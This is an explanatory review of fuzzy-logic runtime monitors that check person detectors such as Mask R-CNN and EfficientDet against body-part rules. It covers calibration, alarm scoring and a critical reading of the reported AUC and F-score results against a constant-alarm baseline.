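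In the main experiments, the alarm score for the whole image is the highest average of M over any window of 33 × 33 pixels, which is about as high as a typical head in the test images. In logical terms, the score expresses that there is some pixel around which all pixels break the rule, with the mean for "all" and the maximum for "some". A single noisy pixel with M = 1 adds less than 0.001 to a window's average, but it would be enough to raise the alarm if the score were the maximum of M over all pixels.

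The maximum is the less cautious choice here, because it gives the weakest alarm of any fuzzy OR. But the OR from product logic would be useless, because it would return practically 1 for a 400 × 400 image even if M were only 0.001 at each of the 160,000 pixels.

Averaging makes the alarm depend heavily on the person's size. In the study's labels, limbs are lines whose width is 5% of the person's height. For someone 100 pixels tall, an arm is five pixels wide, so a vertical arm fills 5/33 of a window. Even if the rule fails completely on the arm, the average is only 0.15. One arm could raise the average to 0.5 only if the person were about 330 pixels tall. Several limbs in one window or concept masks wider than the labels raise the score, but a threshold of 0.5 is too high for small figures.

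### Calibrating the concept models

A model is calibrated if its confidences match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the pixels it marks "arm" with confidence 0.8 lie on an arm. Schwalbe and her co-authors argue that fuzzy logic needs calibration because a higher truth value has to mean "more true". For a single concept, it would be enough to rank pixels correctly, which a model could still do if it doubled all its small confidences. But the rule combines several concept models with a detector, so its result is hard to interpret if 0.6 means something different for "arm" than for "person".

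The training loss strongly affects the model's output P for each pixel. Plain cross-entropy sums −log P over the pixels that belong to the concept and −log(1 − P) over all other pixels. If 4% of a group of similar-looking pixels lie on an arm, this loss is lowest when the model outputs 0.04 for all of them, which is the calibrated value.

Net2Vec's balanced cross-entropy loss counts each arm pixel 24 times as much as a background pixel when arms cover 4% of pixels. The model then returns 0.5 where the true chance of an arm is 0.04, and 0.95 where it is 0.44. The Dice loss from the 2021 study limits the penalty for a confident mistake, while the cross-entropy penalty grows without bound.

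To correct the confidences after training, the 2022 paper uses the Laplace approximation, following Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*. Ordinary training produces one set of weights, although slightly different weights would fit the labels almost as well. The method takes this uncertainty into account:

1. It places a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution, over the possible weights, centred on the trained ones.
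2. It computes the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves upwards in each direction.
3. It inverts this matrix to get the covariance Σ of the Gaussian. Directions in which the loss hardly rises receive a large variance.
4. For an activation vector x with score z, it computes the variance v = xᵀΣx and replaces z by z / √(1 + πv/8) before applying the sigmoid.

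A score of z = 2 normally becomes a confidence of 0.88, but with a variance of v = 8 the correction lowers it to 0.73. The correction moves every confidence towards 0.5 but never across it, so a yes-or-no decision at 0.5 stays the same. The variance is large for activations unlike those in training. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the correction keeps confidence below a fixed limit however far an input is from the training data, while an uncorrected network can approach certainty there. They also show that treating only the last layer this way is enough for such a limit.

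This suits concept models, which are single layers on top of a fixed network. The Hessian has about 263,000 entries for a VGG16 concept model with 513 parameters, but would have 1.6 quadrillion for a whole network with 40 million weights.

Schwalbe reports the effect for concept models in Mask R-CNN, averaged over the five body parts. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of pixels with similar confidence, weighted by group size. The maximum calibration error is the largest of these gaps.

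| Training loss | Expected error | Maximum error | Best set IoU | Threshold for best set IoU | Set IoU at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 0.001 | 0.146 | 0.297 | 0.23 | 0.218 |
| … with Laplace | 0.001 | 0.140 | 0.297 | 0.24 | 0.218 |
| Dice | 0.010 | 0.621 | 0.265 | 0.59 | 0.263 |
| … with Laplace | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.264 | 0.52 | 0.263 |
| Balanced cross-entropy | 0.083 | 0.879 | 0.115 | 0.95 | 0.047 |
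| … with Laplace | 0.022 | 0.772 | 0.228 | 0.91 | 0.056 |

Plain cross-entropy is the best calibrated by a wide margin, and the paper uses it for all later experiments. The Laplace approximation considerably improves the calibration of the other two losses, but they remain worse than plain cross-entropy. It hardly changes plain cross-entropy, probably because thousands of labelled images leave little uncertainty about a few hundred weights.

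The expected error makes all these models look better than they are, because nearly all pixels are easy background. If arms covered 4% of the pixels, a useless model that returned 0.04 everywhere would have an expected error of 0. The maximum error is more informative. Even for plain cross-entropy, the worst group of pixels is off by about 15 percentage points.

The advantage in set IoU also depends on the threshold. Models trained with plain cross-entropy seldom reach high confidences, so they perform best with a threshold of about 0.23. At 0.5, the Dice models find body parts better, with a set IoU of 0.263 against 0.218 for the cross-entropy models. Anyone who wants yes-or-no masks from the cross-entropy models has to tune the threshold first.

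Schwalbe and her co-authors calibrate only the concept models, not the detector's confidences. The expected error of the person mask is 0.044 for Mask R-CNN and 0.071 for EfficientDet D1, the smaller of the two detectors. The person half of the rule is therefore much less well calibrated than the body-part half, at least by this measure.

### Three uses for the score

To keep the background from outweighing the limbs, Schwalbe and her co-authors average only over pixels where M exceeds 0.001, following their own advice about subsets. To find odd cases, developers evaluate the rule on a set of images and inspect those with the lowest truth values. If the odd images have something in common, developers can add similar ones to the training data.

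Averaged over a whole test set, the score measures how consistently a network follows the rule, so it can also be used to compare different networks, or versions of one network trained on different datasets. In the thesis, Schwalbe suggests that it could help decide when to stop training. Such comparisons need some care because each network's score depends partly on the quality of its own concept models. For example, a network whose concept models find no limbs would get a perfect score.

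The rule serves as a monitor while the detector is running. It needs only the detector's normal pass over the image and a little extra computation, and the pixel version shows where in the image the problem is. A car could ignore an alarm far from its path, lower its confidence in one part of the image, or pass the alarm to the component that decides whether to brake. Monitors that estimate a detector's uncertainty can flag unfamiliar images and close decisions, but they don't check for contradictions.

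## What the rule monitor found on two person detectors

Schwalbe and colleagues tested the rule in 2022 on two detectors with published weights, Mask R-CNN and the roughly three times smaller EfficientDet D1. Both were trained to detect people on the MS COCO training images. The test used 2,693 of the 5,000 MS COCO validation images, apparently the ones that show people, so it does not measure how often the monitor would raise an alarm on a street with no people.

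The concept models reached these set IoUs, first with the best threshold for each and then with a threshold of 0.5:

| Body part | Mask R-CNN, best | Mask R-CNN, 0.5 | EfficientDet, best | EfficientDet, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.436 | 0.424 | 0.340 | 0.296 |
| Arm | 0.330 | 0.254 | 0.305 | 0.242 |
| Leg | 0.326 | 0.264 | 0.310 | 0.246 |
| Ankle | 0.210 | 0.132 | 0.142 | 0.059 |
| Wrist | 0.184 | 0.119 | 0.150 | 0.069 |

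Mask R-CNN's concept models are better than the other detector's for every body part. Results are worst for wrists and ankles, but this matters little for the rule because the labels for arms and legs already include them.

Mask R-CNN also follows the rule more closely. In Product logic, the rule's average truth value is 0.992 for Mask R-CNN and 0.982 for EfficientDet. This average includes all the background (only the search for odd images leaves it out), so the distance from 1 is more informative, and it is about twice as large for EfficientDet. Mask R-CNN scored higher in every version of the rule that Schwalbe and colleagues tried. They conclude that the more accurate detector is also the more logical one. However, the monitor's value, a(1 − b), also depends on the person value b, so some of the gap may reflect lower confidence rather than worse logic. A detector that finds everyone with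 a confidence of 0.7 scores worse than one that finds the same people with a confidence of 0.95.

### Missed pixels

A monitor is useful only if its alarms coincide with errors. At the pixel level, Schwalbe and colleagues count a pixel as an error if it lies inside a labelled person box but the detector's person mask is no higher than 0.5 there. They measure how well alarms match these errors by the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every alarm threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen missed pixel gets a stronger alarm than a randomly chosen other pixel, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

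The AUC is about 0.83 for Mask R-CNN and between 0.84 and 0.85 for EfficientDet, with hardly any difference between Boolean and fuzzy logic.

Part of this result doesn't depend on the concept models, because a pixel inside a confident person box can't be a missed pixel, and the factor 1 − b keeps the monitor's output low there too. The detectors' pixel accuracy and set IoU imply that such boxes cover about a fifth of all pixels. A monitor that raised an alarm everywhere else would have an AUC of about 0.6 without any concept models. The concept models raise the AUC from about 0.6 to 0.83, a clear gain.

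The monitor can have a good AUC without marking most of the missed area, because AUC also counts score differences far below the alarm threshold. The rule can't fire on a torso or on the background in the corner of a labelled box, so many missed pixels never raise an alarm.

### An alarm on every image

Schwalbe and colleagues call an image faulty if missed pixels fill at least half of any 33 × 33 window. By this definition, 27.7% of the test images are faulty, though the paper doesn't say for which detector.

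An image counts as faulty if a box leaves out a strip 17 pixels wide along someone's side, even if the detector missed no one. A missed person whose box is only 16 pixels wide can't make an image faulty alone. The share of faulty images depends heavily on the window size, rising to 49.1% with a window of 17 × 17 pixels and to 95% if a single missed pixel is enough.

The main results for images are F-scores, which combine two quantities. Precision, P, is the share of alarms that are right, and recall, R, is the share of faulty images that raise an alarm. The formula is

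Fβ = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R)

F1 gives both the same weight, F10 depends almost entirely on recall, and F0.1 almost entirely on precision. The scores are hard to judge without a point of comparison, and the simplest is a monitor that raises an alarm on every image. Its recall is 1 and its precision is the share of faulty images. The table compares it with the calibrated versions of the rule:

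| Detector and monitor | AUC | F1 at threshold 0.5 | Best F1 | Best F0.1 | Best F10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN, Boolean | 0.620 | 0.144 | 0.458 | 0.423 | 0.975 |
| Mask R-CNN, Łukasiewicz | 0.632 | 0.295 | 0.461 | 0.492 | 0.975 |
| Mask R-CNN, Product | 0.632 | 0.243 | 0.465 | 0.470 | 0.975 |
| Alarm on every image (27.7% faulty) | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.975 |
| EfficientDet, Boolean | 0.676 | 0.411 | 0.749 | 0.895 | 0.993 |
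| EfficientDet, Łukasiewicz | 0.695 | 0.592 | 0.755 | 0.899 | 0.993 |
| EfficientDet, Product | 0.696 | 0.523 | 0.753 | 0.896 | 0.993 |
| Alarm on every image (58% faulty) | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.993 |

The 58% is an estimate. At a fault rate of 27.7%, a constant alarm has an F10 of 0.975, exactly what every version of the rule achieves on Mask R-CNN, so the published rate probably belongs to that detector. For a constant alarm, EfficientDet's F10 of 0.993 would correspond to a fault rate of about 58%. The true rate can't be much higher, because the table gives the best F10 over all thresholds, and a threshold of 0 produces the constant alarm. It could be lower, but all six versions of the rule, calibrated or not, have the same F10, probably because each reaches its best value by raising an alarm on practically every image.

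EfficientDet's rate of 58% doesn't mean that it is twice as bad as Mask R-CNN, because the window was 33 pixels for both detectors but their images differed in size. EfficientDet received images of 640 × 640 pixels and Mask R-CNN images of 400 × 400. If the masks had the same sizes as the images, the window covered a smaller part of the scene for EfficientDet, so smaller errors were enough to make an image faulty.

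Schwalbe and colleagues say that a single rule can uncover "a substantial proportion of detection errors", and Schwalbe repeats the claim in the thesis. Recall alone can't support this claim, since the constant alarm uncovers every error. For EfficientDet, they give the example of a recall of at least 0.98 with a precision of at least 0.60. At a fault rate of 58%, a monitor with these values would raise an alarm on about 95% of the images and would be only two percentage points more precise than the constant alarm.

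The best F1 is also only slightly higher than that of a constant alarm. Across all versions, it lies between 0.455 and 0.466 for Mask R-CNN, compared with 0.43 for the constant alarm, and between 0.749 and 0.755 for EfficientDet, compared with 0.74. With the default threshold of 0.5, every version has a lower F1 than the constant alarm. These F-scores are therefore no evidence that the rule finds a substantial share of the errors without raising too many false alarms.

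### Few alarms, but good ones

The monitor does better when it raises few alarms. For EfficientDet, Schwalbe and colleagues report a precision of at least 0.95 at a recall of at least 0.1. With 58% of the images faulty, that would mean about 165 alarms, of which 157 are right. Picking 165 images at random would turn up about 96 faulty ones. The monitor can therefore help an engineer find images to inspect, although at this setting it misses nine out of ten faulty images.

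For Mask R-CNN, the best F0.1 is 0.492, compared with 0.28 for the constant alarm. At that setting, about half of the alarms are right. The monitor does better than chance but is probably too unreliable to trigger a brake.

The paper states that fuzzy logic substantially outperforms Boolean logic on measures that favour precision, such as F0.1. This holds only for Mask R-CNN, where calibrated Łukasiewicz logic raises the score from 0.423 to 0.492. On EfficientDet, all versions score between 0.895 and 0.899, and uncalibrated Boolean logic ties for the highest score.

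Fuzzy logic's clearest advantage is that it tolerates a badly chosen threshold. With the default of 0.5, Łukasiewicz logic raises the F1 on Mask R-CNN from 0.144 to 0.295, because its OR adds up the values of the body parts and more windows reach 0.5. Once each version has its best threshold, the lead shrinks to about 0.01. Calibration also has little effect, changing image-level AUC by at most 0.007, and the paper gives no error bars for the monitors.

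Schwalbe and colleagues compare the rule only with other versions of itself. They don't test it against a monitor that needs no concepts, such as one that flags every person box with medium confidence, so it is hard to tell how much of the image-level result depends on limbs.

### A second rule, for people who aren't there

The first rule is used to find missed people, and a second, "A person should have a body part", is used to find false positives by checking each predicted box separately. Leaving aside any smoothing, the alarm in Product logic is c(1 − ca), where c is the box's confidence and a is the highest body-part value inside it. With c = 0.9, the alarm is 0.82 for a box on a lamp post with a = 0.1, and 0.25 for a box on a real person with a = 0.8.

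Schwalbe and colleagues count a box as a false positive if its confidence exceeds 0.5 and labelled person boxes cover less than 20% of it. By this definition, 1.6% of Mask R-CNN's boxes and 0.03% of EfficientDet's are false positives. The AUC is about 0.93 for Mask R-CNN. For EfficientDet it is about 0.99 with Boolean and Product logic and 0.89 with Łukasiewicz logic.

These values are much higher than for the first rule, but they may overstate how well the monitor works. A share of 0.03% suggests that the count includes the many boxes that EfficientDet gives a low confidence. By definition, such boxes can't be false positives, and they can't raise a strong alarm because the alarm never exceeds c. A monitor that looked only at the confidence would also get these boxes right.

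The second rule clearly beats an alarm on every box. Its F10 is about 0.85 on Mask R-CNN, against 0.62 for that baseline, and between 0.45 and 0.48 on EfficientDet, against 0.03. Precision remains poor because false positives are rare. The best F1 is 0.251 for Mask R-CNN and 0.118 for EfficientDet. Schwalbe and colleagues report much better results on large boxes.

EfficientDet's 0.118 comes from the Boolean version. With tuned thresholds, Łukasiewicz logic reaches only 0.082 and Product logic 0.080, and the Boolean version also scores higher on F0.1 (0.115 against at most 0.050) and F10. Fuzzy logic scores higher only at the default threshold, with 0.028 against 0.024. There are so few false positives that a handful of boxes could change the ranking, but the result contradicts any general claim that fuzzy rules work better.

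### What the odd images showed

Schwalbe and colleagues also inspected the images on which the first rule scored worst. They found three patterns:

- Mask R-CNN sometimes draws too small a box when an object, or the person's own body, hides the middle of a person and splits the visible parts.
- Features of people seem to get mixed up with those of animals and puppets in Mask R-CNN.
- EfficientDet misses people whose faces are only slightly hidden, for example by an object or the edge of the image.

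The first and third patterns are useful because they suggest a remedy, such as adding training images of partly hidden people. The second is more ambiguous. If a concept model marks a dog's leg as a leg and the detector detects no person, the detector is right and the alarm is false. The paper doesn't report how many images fit each pattern, or whether retraining on such images helps.

This use doesn't require high recall, because a developer with a large set of unlabelled images needs a short list with many errors on it. On EfficientDet, the strongest alarms provide such a list.

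### Limits and a larger test

Schwalbe and colleagues acknowledge that a concept model may mark the wrong thing because its training went badly, because its example images were biased, or because the network doesn't represent the concept well enough. Later work by Schwalbe's group on image backgrounds gave reason to take the possibility of biased examples seriously.

The rules can also carry human bias. The paper mentions assumptions about anatomy, which could lead to unfair safety guarantees. The second rule, for instance, might cast doubt on a correct detection of someone whose limbs are missing or hidden under a long coat. Schwalbe and colleagues also call their conversion of boxes into masks simplistic and admit that the fixed window does not account for a person's size.

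The tests covered two convolutional detectors and one collection of everyday photographs. An undated thesis proposal from Schwalbe's former group at the University of Lübeck, *Runtime Verification of Computer Vision Deep Neural Networks against Symbolic Constraints*, says the method "has only been showcased on a very small setup". The student would compare small detectors with large ones, convolutional networks with vision transformers (a newer design used in many current vision models), and everyday photographs with driving scenes. The student would also build a varied set of rules and find out what makes a broken rule a good sign of an error.

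The proposal includes a plan to weigh false alarms against the true errors uncovered, the comparison most needed to assess the 2022 claim. A constant alarm and a monitor based on the detector's confidence would be easy to add.

### Searching for images that break a rule

A test on photographs finds only the contradictions that those photographs happen to trigger. In 2025, Dankworth and Schwalbe proposed searching for contradictions deliberately. Their method adapts adversarial attacks, in which a program looks for a tiny change to an image that makes a network give a wrong answer. Their program looks for a change that makes the network's outputs break a rule.

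Their example is "if something is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign". A changed image breaks this rule if the network still registers "red" and "octagonal" but no longer outputs "stop sign". They also consider the rule "if something is not octagonal, it is not a stop sign". The network can break this rule by still outputting "stop sign", even with high confidence, when it no longer registers an octagon. An ordinary attack would miss this case because the output is still correct.

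The search can use existing attack programs. Fuzzy logic turns the rule into a single number that depends on the image, and the program follows the slope of that number downwards until the rule fails. The search needs this slope, which was irrelevant when the rule was only used to score photographs.

Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that the set of outputs that break such a rule is never larger than the set that an ordinary attack accepts. An ordinary attack needs only "not a stop sign", whereas breaking the first rule takes "red and octagonal and not a stop sign". They present this as a reduced search space, but having fewer acceptable outputs doesn't make an attack easier. Every image that breaks the rule also counts as a success for the ordinary attack, so breaking the rule takes at least as large a change to the image as removing the output "stop sign".

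The practical benefits in the 2025 paper are hypotheses. Dankworth and Schwalbe expect that the search space will shrink in practice too, and that retraining on the images the search finds will efficiently make a network both more logical and harder to fool. They planned experiments on handwritten digits, traffic signs and ImageNet photographs. They foresee that retraining the network may ruin the attached concept models, because those models fit the old activations.

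They also suspect that concepts are easier to attack than logic. An ordinary attack on a stop sign may simply switch off "red" or "octagonal" inside the network, which then changes the output. Similarly, an attack that hides a pedestrian might also switch off "arm", in which case the monitor would not raise an alarm.

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda for machines such as self-driving cars and drones, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) state that any monitor is valid only if the representations through which it observes the system are correct. They add that testing can help set a monitor's threshold, but that a threshold found this way is not a formal guarantee.

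In their design, an alarm can hand control to a simpler, verified controller that brakes or slows down, so a false alarm can make the car do so needlessly. With the high-recall setting for EfficientDet, the car would hand over control on nearly every image that shows a person.

Zheng and colleagues also want each learned component to output "unknown" when it can't evaluate its input, so that later components don't treat a guess as a fact. The concept models have no such output, so a value near 0 for "arm" can mean either that the arm is absent or that the network has failed to register it.
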